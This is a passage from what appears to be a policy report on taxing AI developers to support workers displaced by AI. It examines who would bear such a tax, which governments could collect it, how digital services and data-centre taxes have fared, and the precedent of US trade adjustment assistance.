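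Spending exceeded the tax revenue almost from the start, and the fund borrowed from the Treasury nearly every year. Black lung disease takes years to develop, so the fund had to support people made ill by work they had done long before the tax existed. The tax base then shrank as power stations switched to gas and renewable energy. US coal production fell by about half between 2008 and 2023, while former miners still needed their benefits. Several coal companies went bankrupt and left the fund to pay claims they had owed. Inflation also reduced the value of the $1.10 tax, which now buys about a third of what it did in 1986.

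Congress forgave about $6.5 billion of the fund's debt in 2008, but the fund kept borrowing. In 2017 it borrowed about $1.3 billion, mostly to repay earlier loans. Congress also let the tax rate fall by more than half in 2019 and again for part of 2022, before making the higher rate permanent.

AI sales are growing, so a fund for displaced workers might have plenty of money at first. But a 55-year-old who never finds comparable work could need help for a decade, and by then competition might have cut AI prices or moved the profits to other companies. Because the coal fund could borrow, miners kept receiving benefits when the tax fell short. An AI fund with the same right could also keep paying displaced workers, with taxpayers in general covering whatever the developers did not.

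## Who would bear the cost of the tax

A tax on AI developers might not make them poorer, even if it raised enough money. A developer that owes the tax can raise its prices, pay its suppliers and staff less, or accept a lower profit. Hebous and Klemm (2026) argue in *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?* that the burden of AI taxes ultimately falls on people. Those people could be the developers' shareholders, their customers, or workers.

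### Who can walk away

In a competitive market, the burden depends on how easily buyers and sellers can do without each other. The demand elasticity, εD, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price they pay rises by 1 per cent. The supply elasticity, εS, is the percentage by which sellers cut what they offer when the price they receive falls by 1 per cent. For a small tax:

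buyers' share = εS / (εS + εD)

Suppose developers charge $10 for a million tokens, and Congress imposes a tax of 10 per cent of whatever customers pay. If sellers respond twice as strongly as buyers to a change in price (εS = 2 and εD = 1), buyers bear two-thirds of the tax. The price rises to about $10.71, of which the government takes $1.07 and developers keep $9.64. Customers pay 7.1 per cent more, so they buy 7.1 per cent less. Developers receive 3.6 per cent less and respond twice as strongly, so they cut what they offer by the same 7.1 per cent. At any other split, developers would offer more or less than customers wanted to buy, and the price would move again.

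Supply usually responds more to price over time. This year's data centres are already built, and their owners would rather rent them out cheaply than leave them empty, so sellers bear most of the tax at first. Over several years, investors decide whether to build more. If they can earn as much elsewhere, they will hold back until customers pay $11.11, which again leaves developers with $10 after tax.

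Market power changes how much of the tax customers bear. Suppose only one developer has a model good enough for the job. Running it costs $4 per million tokens, and sales fall steadily as the price rises, reaching zero at $16. The most profitable price is $10, halfway between $4 and $16. With a 10 per cent tax, the developer has to charge $4.44 to cover its $4 cost, which raises the most profitable price to $10.22, halfway between $4.44 and $16. Customers bear only 22 cents of the $1.02 tax on each million tokens.

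| Market | Customers pay | Developer keeps | Customers' share of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many sellers, supply twice as responsive as demand | $10.71 | $9.64 | 67% |
| Many sellers, data centres full, supply a quarter as responsive as demand | $10.20 | $9.18 | 20% |
| Many sellers, any amount available at a cost of $10 | $11.11 | $10.00 | 100% |
| One seller, running cost of $4 | $10.22 | $9.20 | 22% |
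| One seller, no running cost | $10.00 | $9.00 | 0% |

The last row is the basis of a common defence of revenue taxes on technology companies. If serving another customer costs a company nothing, the price that maximises its revenue also maximises what it keeps after a percentage tax, so the tax gives it no reason to change its price. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* explains that the owners of companies such as Google and Facebook might therefore bear such taxes. But *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026), warns that this result may not hold when platforms compete.

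It also fits AI less well than online advertising, because every answer from a model uses computing time. And market power doesn't guarantee that owners bear the tax. With some patterns of demand, a monopolist maximizes its profit by charging double its running cost per unit. If that cost is $5, a tax of $1 per unit would raise the price from $10 to $12.

### From the developer to the policyholder

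Suppose the developer passes on $10,000 of the $18,000 levy on the insurer's subscription and absorbs the other $8,000. The developer's shareholders may not bear the whole $8,000. If higher prices reduce the use of AI, developers will rent less computing, and cloud operators with empty servers will lower their rates. Nvidia sells its chips for far more than they cost to make, so it could also cut its prices and still profit. If these cuts saved the developer $3,000, its shareholders would lose $5,000.

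The insurer may also be able to pass on its $10,000. If every insurer uses AI to process claims, they all face the same increase, and competition won't stop them from adding it to premiums. If most of the insurer's rivals still employ claims handlers, it can't raise premiums without losing customers, so its shareholders pay. An industry that has automated widely is therefore more likely to pass the levy on to households.

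Workers can bear part of the cost even if they don't buy any AI. The Cato Institute argues that a tax on chips, power or data centres is mostly a tax on capital, and that owners shift such taxes to workers by investing less. Employees would earn less if the lower investment left them with worse tools and they produced less as a result. This argument is reasonable for people who work with AI, but it doesn't apply to people whom AI replaces.

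### Workers who gain and workers who lose

Workers who compete with AI gain when it becomes more expensive. A 3 per cent levy would be too small to save the insurer's claims handlers, but it could save jobs elsewhere that were barely worth automating.

Workers who use AI to produce more are likely to lose from the tax. Suppose an accounting firm pays a tax adviser $80,000 a year and spends $6,000 on AI that helps the adviser serve more clients. The adviser's work with the AI brings in $86,000, just enough to cover both costs. The levy adds $180 to the cost of the AI. An adviser with no other offers might have to accept $79,820. If other firms would pay $80,000, the accounting firm has to keep paying that salary and charge its clients a total of $180 more.

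The effect on a whole occupation depends on which kind of AI use is more common. In the model by Growiec and colleagues, a tax that reduced the use of AI would favour programmers over roofers, even though the policy is meant to help the less well-off. All these effects depend on developers passing the tax on to customers.

### What Amazon did with the tax

The closest existing equivalent to a developer levy is the digital services tax, which several countries charge on the revenue that large internet companies earn from local users. Britain's rate is 2 per cent, and France, Italy and Spain charge 3 per cent. Like Casar's levy, these taxes apply whether or not the company makes a profit. Before the French tax took effect, an impact assessment cited by Hebous and colleagues predicted that consumers would bear about 55 per cent of it, businesses that use digital platforms about 40 per cent,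 and the large internet companies about 5 per cent.

Tax Notes' *Amazon Hikes Seller Fees in Wake of French Digital Tax* (2019) reported that Amazon told French merchants in August 2019 that their fees would rise by 3 per cent because of the new tax. A year later, Amazon announced a 2 per cent increase in Britain, according to Tax Foundation's *Who Will Ultimately Pay the UK Digital Services Tax?* On their own, these announcements are weak evidence that the taxes caused the increases, because Amazon might have raised its fees anyway.

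Langenmayr and Muddasani (2025), in *Navigating the Amazon*, tested this by comparing Amazon's fees in Britain, France, Italy and Spain with its fees in Germany, which had no such tax. They used the prices that Amazon published between December 2017 and February 2022 for storing, packing and delivering other merchants' goods. One method suggested that, on average, fees rose by about half the amount of the tax. Another, which allows for countries starting the tax at different times, gave separate results for each country:

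| Country | Tax rate | Estimated rise in Amazon's fees |
|---|---|---|
| France | 3% | 2.5% |
| Spain | 3% | 2.4% |
| Italy | 3% | 1.6%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero |
| Britain | 2% | 6.8% |

The British increase is more than three times the tax, so it probably had other causes. In Italy, Amazon may have absorbed part of the tax to keep attracting merchants. In the revised paper, Langenmayr and Muddasani (2026) conclude that fees in most countries rose by roughly the full amount of the tax.

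The economists then examined whether merchants passed the higher fees on to shoppers. Because the taxes applied to Amazon's fees from merchants but not to its own retail sales, the economists compared merchants' prices with Amazon's for the same products. Merchants' prices rose by 0.8 to 2.6 per cent relative to Amazon's. For a typical product in France, the increase was 25 to 53 cents before value-added tax. In France, Spain and Britain, the extra amount shoppers paid was 1.1 to 2.7 times the tax Amazon owed.

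Books provide a useful check because France and Spain restrict discounts on new books, which made it hard for merchants there to raise prices. The economists found no increase for books in those two countries, though other products became more expensive. In Britain, which has no such rule, book prices rose about as much as other prices.

Merchants can't always pass on so much. In *Incidence of Platform Fees*, Tsai (2021) studied two increases in Amazon's fees that affected only some products. Shoppers bore about 45 per cent of the increases, and merchants bore a larger share. The two studies differ on who bore the higher charges, but neither suggests that Amazon's owners bore most of them.

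### Surcharges on advertising

Internet companies have also passed advertising taxes on to customers, in a business where serving another customer costs them very little. Google's *Country-specific fees in Display & Video 360*, a help page for one of its advertising tools, lists surcharges of 5 per cent for ads shown in Austria and 2 per cent in Britain, the same as the tax rates. In France and Italy, which both tax at 3 per cent, Google has charged 2 per cent and 2.5 per cent respectively, but it will raise both surcharges to 3 per cent in January 2027. It dropped its Canadian surcharge when Canada abandoned its tax.

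Meta absorbed Europe's digital taxes for years. In July 2026 it began adding "location fees" of 2 to 5 per cent in six countries, so an advertiser that buys $100 worth of ads in Italy now pays $103, according to Bloomberg News' *Meta hikes fees for advertisers to cover Europe's digital taxes*. Meta made a net profit of $60.5 billion in 2025, so it could have afforded to keep absorbing the taxes. A company may delay passing on a tax until its competitors have done so, and studies that end before then will miss the increase.

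But a surcharge does not prove that the customer bears the tax. Meta sells ads mainly by auction, so an advertiser willing to spend $100 could bid $97.09 and pay the 3 per cent fee on top, for the same total. If every advertiser did this, Meta's owners would bear the whole tax even though every invoice showed a surcharge. Published price lists, like those for Amazon's fees or AI tokens, are better evidence of who bears it.

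Trade data suggest that buyers bear at least some of the cost of digital services taxes. Hebous and other IMF economists compared countries that adopted these taxes with others between 2005 and 2023. After a country adopted one, its imports of digital services fell relative to its imports of other services, as they would if digital services had become more expensive. The economists acknowledge that this does not establish who bore the cost.

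### How much corporate tax comes out of wages

A tax on developers' profit would be harder to pass on through prices, but employees might still bear part of it. In *Do Higher Corporate Taxes Reduce Wages?*, Fuest, Peichl and Siegloch (2018) studied 6,800 changes that German towns and cities made to their local business tax rates over 20 years. They compared wages before and after each change with wages in places where the rate stayed the same, and estimated that workers bore about half of the tax. Low-skilled, young and female workers bore more than others.

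US evidence gives a similar figure for workers, but it is much less certain. In 2016, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Owen Zidar used changes in state corporate taxes to measure their effects on wages, rents and profits. They estimated that company owners received about 40 per cent of the benefit of a tax cut, workers 30 to 35 per cent and landowners 25 to 30 per cent. Landowners gain because a tax cut attracts companies and workers, who then compete for property.

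Malgouyres, Mayer and Mazet-Sonilhac (2021) found two errors in the study. It ignored, for example, how a tax cut attracts less productive companies, which lowers the average productivity of firms in the state. They put the owners' share closer to 25 per cent than 40. In their reply, *Who Benefits from State Corporate Tax Cuts?*, Suárez Serrato and Zidar (2023) accepted both corrections but calculated new shares close to their original ones: 38.1 per cent for owners, 35 per cent for workers and 26.8 per cent for landowners. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the owners' share runs from about 3 to 74 per cent, and their other methods put the share between 28 and 62 per cent.

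These studies probably overstate how much of a federal profit tax on AI developers would come out of wages. A company can leave a town or a state more easily than it can leave the country. And now that companies can deduct the cost of most equipment and software immediately, the US corporate tax falls more heavily on profits above a normal return, and owners find it harder to shift a tax on those profits to workers.

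If OpenAI or Anthropic cut pay because of a profit tax, the people affected would mostly be engineers and researchers with good offers from other companies. Those offers might keep developers from cutting pay much, and any cuts would do little harm to the displaced workers the tax is meant to help. Workers elsewhere could still lose if the tax led developers to invest less in AI that makes those workers more productive.

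### The AI market in late 2026

Many models can do ordinary AI tasks, such as summarising a letter or sorting an insurance claim, so developers compete mainly on price for this work. If prices are already close to running costs, developers have little profit from which to pay a levy, so buyers will bear most of it. But if customers can switch to an untaxed alternative, such as an open-weight model that they run themselves, a taxed developer would have to absorb the levy or lose the sale.

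The best models are much better than cheaper ones at difficult work such as long programming projects. A software firm that needs one of the best models has few alternatives, so the developer can charge well above what the model costs to run. This resembles a market with one seller, where owners bear more of a percentage tax. But the developer's rivals would owe the same tax, so they would have less reason to hold down their prices if the developer raised its own.

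It is harder to predict who would bear the tax when a developer loses money. OpenAI's revenue does not cover its full costs, but the company may still charge more than it costs to run its models, because much of its spending goes on research and training. A developer trying to win customers might pay the levy from its investors' money for a while, as Meta did from its profits. Investors will eventually expect a return, and the developer will then have to raise prices, cut its spending or stop competing. The levy makes each of these more likely.

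Who pays in the first few years could depend on existing contracts. Suppose that before the levy passed, the insurer agreed to pay the developer $600,000 a year for three years. If the contract lets the developer add new taxes to the bill, the insurer pays the levy from the first day. If not, the developer bears the $54,000 levied over the three years and can't raise its price until the contract is renewed. Many business contracts make the buyer pay sales tax but leave the seller to pay tax on its own income. A levy on revenue resembles both taxes, so lawyers would probably argue about which rule applied.

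The price of a given quality of AI is falling so fast that developers could pass the entire tax on to customers without announcing a price increase. Customers might not notice, and researchers would find it hard to measure how much had been passed on, because they would have to estimate how far prices would have fallen without the tax.

Developers and their suppliers would probably bear a substantial part of a new tax at first, because contracts are still running and data centres are already built. Within several years, customers would probably bear most of it. Owners would keep bearing more of the tax on the best models, as long as no rival caught up. The evidence comes from other digital markets, because no country has taxed AI developers in this way for long enough to show who pays.

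### Taxes that owners cannot easily pass on

The choice of tax base affects how much of the tax owners bear. The table compares the earlier developer, which has a running cost of $4 and a price of $10, with many developers that sell at cost. The comparison is based on the assumption that cloud operators pass on all of a compute tax.

| Tax | Customers' share, one powerful developer | Customers' share, many developers selling at cost |
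|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge of $1 per million tokens | 50% | 100% |
| Compute tax that adds $1 to the running cost | 50% | 100% |
| 10% of revenue | 22% | 100% |
| Tax on rent | 0% | No rent to tax |
| One-time transfer of shares | 0% | 0% |

A charge on tokens or computing makes each additional sale more expensive, so even a powerful developer raises its price. A tax on rent gives the developer no reason to do so, because if the government takes half of the rent, the price that earned the most before tax still earns the most after it. This is one reason Hebous and Klemm prefer taxes on rents in the digital economy to a special tax on AI. A one-time transfer of shares also leaves the most profitable price unchanged. However, if owners expected more transfers and invested less, they could pass on some of the cost later, because a shortage of AI would keep prices high.

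A rent tax also has to fall on the companies that receive the rent. If developers compete away their profits while Nvidia keeps charging far more for chips than they cost to make, a rent tax on developers alone will raise almost no revenue. A tax on rent in every industry would also cover Nvidia and any cloud operator or employer that profits from AI.

Casar wants to tax the companies that stand to gain billions from layoffs. AI developers would pay his levy to the government, but it would probably act increasingly like a small sales tax on the businesses that use AI. A 3 per cent levy might raise $4.5 billion. If customers bore two-thirds of that, they would pay $3 billion, most of it from firms that had dismissed nobody, and developers and their suppliers would pay the other $1.5 billion. Congress could ban developers from listing the levy on invoices, but it would have to control prices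 to stop them from charging more.

If lawmakers want to slow the replacement of workers, the tax can still work when AI companies pass it on to customers, since, as Faivre and Cen point out, a corrective tax often works through higher prices. If lawmakers want the companies' owners to pay for displaced workers' support, they should tax economic rent or take shares in the companies. A levy on revenue falls partly on customers and partly on owners, in a split that Congress can't set and that will change with the market.

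## Which governments could collect the tax

Nearly all the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, but their data centres are in dozens of countries and people everywhere could lose work to their models. A US federal levy could pay to retrain workers in Ohio but would do nothing for workers in Portugal, even if a Portuguese insurer bought the same software as an Ohio insurer and dismissed as many claims handlers.

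A country with no AI developer can't take a developer's shares, and it usually can't tax a developer's profit either. Under most tax treaties, a country may tax a foreign company's profit only if the company has a fixed base there, such as an office. A country without a developer can still tax the AI that residents buy, the computers within its borders, and the profits of local employers that automate. Taxing those employers' profits may raise the most. If the Portuguese insurer gained $690,000 a year, like the American one, a 25 per cent profit tax would raise about $170,000, compared with $18,000 from a 3 per cent levy on its $600,000 subscription.

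### One query in three countries

A claims handler at the Portuguese insurer sends a query to an AI model developed by a San Francisco company and run in a Swedish data centre. Governments could base the tax on the location of the company, the data centre or the customer.

If the tax is based on where the company is resident, the United States collects the money. The easiest way for a developer to avoid the tax is to transfer the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have that subsidiary sell to foreign customers. Moving the headquarters is harder, because US law treats a company that reincorporates abroad as American if its old shareholders own at least 80 per cent of the new company. But people founding a company can choose another country from the start.

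If the tax is owed where the computers are, the developer could avoid paying it in Sweden by sending the query to Norway instead. The answer would arrive a few thousandths of a second later, and the claims handler wouldn't notice. Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on electricity or water could lead AI companies to move computing abroad to the cheapest jurisdiction. A shortage of data centres limits this at first, since new ones take years to build. Training is even easier to move than answering queries, because no customer is waiting.

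If the tax is based on the customer's location, Portugal collects it. This kind of tax is the hardest to avoid by relocating, because the insurer's staff and policyholders stay in Portugal even if the developer moves its headquarters or servers. The easiest way to avoid it is to hide the customer's location. For example, an insurer with branches in ten countries could buy AI for all of them through a subsidiary in a country without the tax, although tax officials could respond by asking where employees use the software.

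Taxing AI developers where their customers are still raises no revenue for some countries that lose jobs. If an American bank replaces a call centre in the Philippines with AI, the bank, the developer and the servers may all be in the United States, which leaves the Philippines with no sale to tax.

Countries that choose different rules could also tax the same sale twice. If the United States taxed its developers' worldwide revenue at 3 per cent and Portugal taxed its residents' purchases at 3 per cent, the two would take 6 per cent of a Portuguese insurer's bill from an American developer, unless one gave credit for the other. Treaties against double taxation mostly cover taxes on income, not revenue.

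### What value-added tax already collects

Most countries with a VAT already apply it to digital services from abroad. A foreign developer that sells a €20 subscription to a household in Portugal adds Portuguese VAT of 23 per cent, or €4.60. It can pay the tax through one online registration that covers the whole European Union. The developer works out where the customer lives from evidence such as the billing address, the bank's country and the IP address.

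Business customers usually calculate the VAT themselves and deduct it, so it costs them nothing. But European insurers can't deduct most of the VAT on what they buy, because their premiums are exempt from VAT. The Portuguese insurer would owe $138,000 in VAT on its $600,000 subscription and couldn't deduct most of it. A 3 per cent levy would be less than a seventh of that VAT bill. Since wages carry no VAT, the tax already gives European insurers, banks and hospitals a reason to keep work with their own staff.

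Governments are still deciding what VAT should cover. KPMG's *Taxation of the digitalized economy* (2026) lists a consultation that Australia opened in June 2026 on when its version of VAT applies to foreign companies' digital products. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg Government that extending VAT to digital services it doesn't yet cover would be better than a new tax on AI. The revenue would not be earmarked for displaced workers.

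### The fight over digital services taxes

Many governments wanted a share of foreign companies' profits, which VAT does not give them. Several therefore adopted digital services taxes, which apply to local revenue. The table uses the Tax Foundation's list for Europe and Turkey as of April 2026 and adds the taxes that Canada and India abandoned.

| Country | Rate | What it taxes | Recent history |
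|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 5% | Online advertising | In force since 2020 |
| France | 3% | Online platforms and targeted advertising | Constitutional Council upheld it in September 2025 |
| Italy | 3% | Advertising, online platforms and user data | Minimum revenue thresholds ended in January 2025 |
| Spain | 3% | Advertising and user data | In force since 2021 |
| Turkey | 5% | Advertising, digital content and paid social media services | Falls to 2.5% in January 2027 |
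| Britain | 2% | Social media, search engines and online marketplaces | Still in force as an interim measure |
| Canada | 3% | Online marketplaces, advertising, social media and user data | Withdrawn in June 2025 |
| India | 6% | Online advertising | Repealed in 2025 |

PwC's *State of play of DSTs and other similar measures* also lists Kenya and Nepal among the countries with their own versions of the digital services tax. Most of these taxes would not apply to the insurer's AI subscription, because lawmakers wrote them for advertising and online marketplaces. A developer that sold advertising in its chatbot might owe several of them, but a government that wanted to tax AI subscriptions would generally have to rewrite its law.

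The US government considers these taxes discriminatory. France, for example, taxes only companies with at least €750 million in worldwide revenue and €25 million in France, which exempts most French firms but not the large American ones. In 2019 the United States threatened tariffs of up to 100 per cent on French goods such as champagne and handbags. In October 2021 Austria, Britain, France, Italy and Spain agreed to drop their taxes once a global deal took effect, and the United States withdrew its tariff threats, but that agreement has since lapsed.

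In June 2026 President Trump threatened any country that adopted a digital services tax with an immediate 100 per cent tariff on all its goods. CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* reports that the tariff would override any trade agreement. Trump may lack the power to act that fast. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court struck down his emergency-powers tariffs in February, and that the law he turned to next allows tariffs for only 150 days. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows longer-lasting tariffs against discriminatory practices, but only after an investigation.

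Even so, the threats have worked on several countries. To restart trade talks, Canada dropped its tax on 30 June 2025, the day companies were due to start paying, according to DW's *Canada axes digital tax to ease Trump trade tensions* (2025). India repealed a 2 per cent levy in 2024 and its advertising tax in 2025. Malaysia and other Southeast Asian countries agreed not to tax US social media platforms, as Bloomberg Government's *It’s Time to Abandon Digital Services Taxes for a Superior System* (2026) reports.

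A levy on AI developers would expose a small exporting country to the same threat of American tariffs while raising little money. If its residents bought $2 billion of American AI a year, a 3 per cent levy would raise $60 million. If it exported $20 billion of goods to the United States, a 1 per cent tariff would cost $200 million, part of which its exporters would bear. A tax that treats local and foreign sellers alike is easier to defend, although Trump has also complained about VAT.

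### The global deal that failed

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, worked with more than 100 others to negotiate a deal that was supposed to replace digital services taxes. Linklaters' *OECD publishes treaty to shake up taxing rights over tech multinationals* describes the draft treaty for the first part of the deal, called Pillar One. The treaty would have let countries tax some of the profit of very large multinationals wherever those companies earned revenue, even if they had no office there. In return, countries would have given up their digital services taxes.

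The formula shared out a quarter of any profit above 10 per cent of revenue. For a developer with revenue of $100 billion and a profit of $30 billion, the first $10 billion of profit would have been excluded, and its customers' countries would have divided the right to tax $5 billion, a quarter of the remaining $20 billion. A country with 1 per cent of the sales could have taxed $50 million of profit. At a rate of 20 per cent, it would have raised $10 million, a third of what a 3 per cent levy on the same sales would raise. It would have received nothing from a developer that made a loss.

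The treaty could not take effect without the United States, because it needed ratification by countries that were home to at least 60 per cent of the companies involved. Congressional staff estimated that the treaty would cost the US government $1.4 billion in revenue. Miller & Chevalier's *No Summer Vacation (Yet) From Multilateral Tax Initiatives* says that negotiators have turned to a new dialogue on the digital economy instead of trying to revive the treaty. EY (2026) reports that Rebecca Burch, a senior US Treasury tax official, wants countries to examine the evidence before deciding that the existing rules are inadequate.

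United Nations talks on digital taxes are due to finish in 2027. Germany, France, Estonia and Belgium first abstained but have since joined. Bloomberg Government's *UN Digital Tax Talks Are Unlikely to Succeed Where OECD Failed* (2026) argues that the talks are unlikely to produce a coordinated division of taxing rights. The United States has not taken part, so countries that used a UN agreement to tax American developers could still face tariffs.

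The second part of the OECD deal, a global minimum tax of 15 per cent, has taken effect in many countries. It covers multinationals with revenue of at least €750 million. If a company's subsidiary pays only 5 per cent in a low-tax country, the parent company's government can collect the missing 10 per cent. If that government doesn't, other countries where the company operates can.

In January 2026, other countries stopped collecting those missing amounts from groups with a US parent. Herzfeld (2026) explains in *Revived Digital Discussions?* that the agreement treats the US minimum tax on American companies' foreign income as equivalent to the global one. Countries can still top up the tax on profit that an American company reports within their own borders. In *OECD collapse will lock in countries’ tax losses to US firms*, the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax avoidance, accuses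 OECD countries of having "forfeited their tax rights to Trump".

The arrangement changes little for workers in Portugal, though. Even the original minimum tax gave countries no general right to tax a developer's profit just because it has customers there, and it collects very little from companies that make losses.

### What a US state can tax

California would face limits on a token tax like the one Tom Steyer proposed that do not apply to Congress. The Supreme Court reads the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states, as a limit on state taxes. Under a 1977 decision, a state tax on interstate business must:

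- fall on activity with a substantial connection to the state
- cover only the state's fair share of the business
- treat out-of-state companies equally
- bear a fair relation to the services the state provides.

In 2018 the US Supreme Court let South Dakota require sellers with no physical presence there to collect its sales tax. California could therefore probably tax AI sales to Californians wherever the developer was based, but not the worldwide sales of developers in San Francisco. If a developer sold $50 billion of AI, including $6 billion to Californians, a 3 per cent state levy would raise $180 million from it, compared with $1.5 billion if the state could tax all its sales.

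The Internet Tax Freedom Act may be a bigger obstacle. This 1998 federal law, which Congress made permanent in 2016, bans state taxes that discriminate against electronic commerce. A state can't tax something sold online unless it also taxes similar goods or services sold in other ways. If a state taxed AI that processes insurance claims but didn't tax outside firms of human adjusters, developers could argue that the two services were similar. The state would reply that an AI model has no offline equivalent.

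Maryland became the first state to tax digital advertising in 2021 and has been in court over the law since. The tax rate rises from 2.5 to 10 per cent with a company's worldwide revenue. A county judge ruled in October 2022 that the tax violated the Internet Tax Freedom Act, the Commerce Clause and the First Amendment. Maryland's highest court threw out that ruling in May 2023 because the companies should have gone through the state's tax appeals process first.

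In a separate case in August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that Maryland could not stop companies from showing the tax as a separate charge on invoices, because the ban restricted speech. A similar ban for an AI levy could fail for the same reason. By the time of that ruling, the dispute over Maryland's tax had lasted more than four years without a final decision on whether the state could charge it. A state that used a similar AI tax to fund benefits might later have to refund the money after spending it.

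### Data centres, from tax breaks to taxes

States have a stronger legal basis for taxing equipment and electricity inside their borders, but most offer tax breaks to attract data centres. Walczak (2025), in *State Taxation of Data Centers*, finds that most states exempt servers and other data-centre equipment from sales tax. National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* argues that these exemptions are ordinary treatment of business equipment, not a subsidy. This argument follows from the production efficiency principle.

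The exemptions cost states a lot of revenue because equipment accounts for most of the spending on a data centre. In a Tax Foundation comparison of $1 billion data centres, California was the only state that charged sales tax on the equipment, and the first-year bill was $72.6 million. Virginia's exemption was worth $1.6 billion in 2025, more than double the year before, according to the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators.

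In June 2026 Virginia's Senate, which had voted to end data centres' exemption early, accepted a new tax instead. *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (TaxProf Blog, 2026) reports that data centres keep the exemption until 2035 and that the new tax is widely described as the first of its kind in the country. Operators pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028 (Holland & Knight, 2026). The state refunds anything it collects above $600 million a year, so the industry still gains more from the exemption than it pays in the new tax.

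The cap also stops the revenue from growing with AI. Data centres reach it when they use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, a constant draw of 6.2 gigawatts. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* infers from the refunds that lawmakers wanted to balance the budget, not discourage data centres.

Early collections have been poor, even though utilities already meter the electricity. Scott (2026), in *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*, reports that the state collected about $26 million of the about $100 million it should have collected for July and August. Late payments or a mistaken forecast could explain a gap this early.

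Virginia's tax on data centre electricity helps reduce health insurance costs for 200,000 Virginians, but the revenue is not tied to displaced workers. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, warns that the state could acquire an interest in having more data centres built. The computers in Virginia may also be replacing workers in Ohio or Portugal, whose governments collect nothing from the tax.

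### How easily data centres move

Estimates of how many data centres depend on tax breaks differ widely. Justice and Shepherd (2025) at the University of Georgia conclude that 70 per cent of Georgia's data centres would exist without the state's sales tax exemption. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) summarises their results. The exemption cost Georgia $474.2 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and the state got back $41.5 million in taxes from the extra activity it generated. That activity supported 8,505 construction jobs but only 1,641 jobs running data centres.

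Virginia's legislative auditors, JLARC, reached a much higher figure in *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), estimating that up to 90 per cent of the activity at data centres using the exemption depended on it. They calculated that the exemption was worth 21 per cent of the data centres' operating costs over 20 years, then applied a general scale that converts cost savings into investment. As they acknowledge, this method leaves out other reasons to choose Virginia, such as its fibre-optic network and its federal customers. The 90 per cent figure is therefore better read as an upper limit.

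Both estimates concern sales tax exemptions, which matter far more to a single data centre than Virginia's electricity tax. A $1 billion data centre drawing 30 megawatts around the clock would pay about $2.9 million a year in electricity tax, compared with California's $72.6 million in the first year. A tax this small probably wouldn't drive many data centres to another state, even if a full sales tax would.

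Companies' threats to move have also become weaker. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* explains that Virginia's lawmakers felt able to demand more because other states were considering restricting or pausing construction. Washington state ended its tax exemption for replacement servers in July 2026, and Ohio's governor has imposed a moratorium on exemptions. But in Illinois, the number of projects with an exemption rose from six in 2020 to 27 by 2024, according to research by Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, cited in Fortune (2026).

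### Customers who switch to untaxed models

A tax based on the customer's location still needs a sale, and a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines may not buy any AI. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best American ones.

Switching to a Chinese model doesn't always avoid the tax. Casar's bill covers companies that sell access to large models, so an American cloud company that offered a Chinese model as a ready-made service could owe the tax. If a customer bought directly from a developer in China, Congress could make the customer report and pay the tax, as European businesses do with VAT. A customer could more easily avoid the tax by renting ordinary servers and installing the model on them, because the cloud company would then be selling only computing. A compute tax would cover that rental. Casar would also charge companies that used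 open-weight models to cut workforce costs, but officials would first have to identify them.

At 3 per cent, few customers would go to this trouble. The insurer would save $18,000 a year, enough to pay an engineer for a month or two, but would have to maintain the system itself. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on purchased AI could encourage companies to develop their own, though they mention the counterargument that a low tax is unlikely to do so because building AI is expensive. At 30 per cent, the insurer would save $180,000 a year, which could pay for a full-time engineer.

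No country has taxed AI sales heavily enough to reveal how many customers would leave, but a simple calculation shows why the tax rate matters. The table starts from $150 billion of sales and assumes that developers pass on the whole tax. It also assumes that customers differ in how much more they would pay for a taxed model than for the best untaxed one, with equal numbers at every point from nothing to 50 per cent of its price.

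| Levy | Sales lost to untaxed models | Revenue if nobody switched | Revenue after switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | $4.5bn | $4.2bn |
| 10% | 20% | $15bn | $12bn |
| 25% | 50% | $37.5bn | $18.8bn |
| 30% | 60% | $45bn | $18bn |

On these assumptions, no levy could raise more than about $19 billion, less than half the $45 billion needed to support a million displaced workers at $45,000 each. The losses would be larger if untaxed models caught up with taxed ones. If no customer would pay more than 10 per cent extra for a taxed model, even a 3 per cent levy would drive away 30 per cent of sales.

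Customers with routine work, such as sorting insurance claims, would probably switch first, because a model some months behind can do that work. The claims handlers would lose their jobs either way, but the insurer that replaced them would stop paying into the fund.

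## What trade adjustment programmes did for displaced workers

A government that taxed AI developers would still have to spend the money on help that works. The closest precedent is help for people who lose their jobs to imports. Cheaper imports, like cheaper software, bring small gains to nearly everyone and large losses to a much smaller group. The United States created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 to compensate that group and help them find new work. The programme accepted new applicants for most of the next 60 years.

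Suppose lower tariffs save each of 100 million households $20 a year, while 20,000 factory workers lose jobs that paid $50,000. Households gain $2 billion and the workers lose $1 billion. A tax of $10 per household would replace all the lost pay and still leave every household $10 better off. The economist Nicholas Kaldor described this kind of compensation in 1939, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026).

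### Sixty years of starts and stops

David McDonald, president of the steelworkers' union, introduced the idea to US politics in 1954 while serving on a presidential commission on foreign economic policy. The commission rejected it by 16 votes to 1. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, took it up, and as president he made it part of the 1962 law that allowed him to cut tariffs. The law promised displaced workers up to 75 per cent of their previous wage for a year, including unemployment insurance, and another 26 weeks for those in training.

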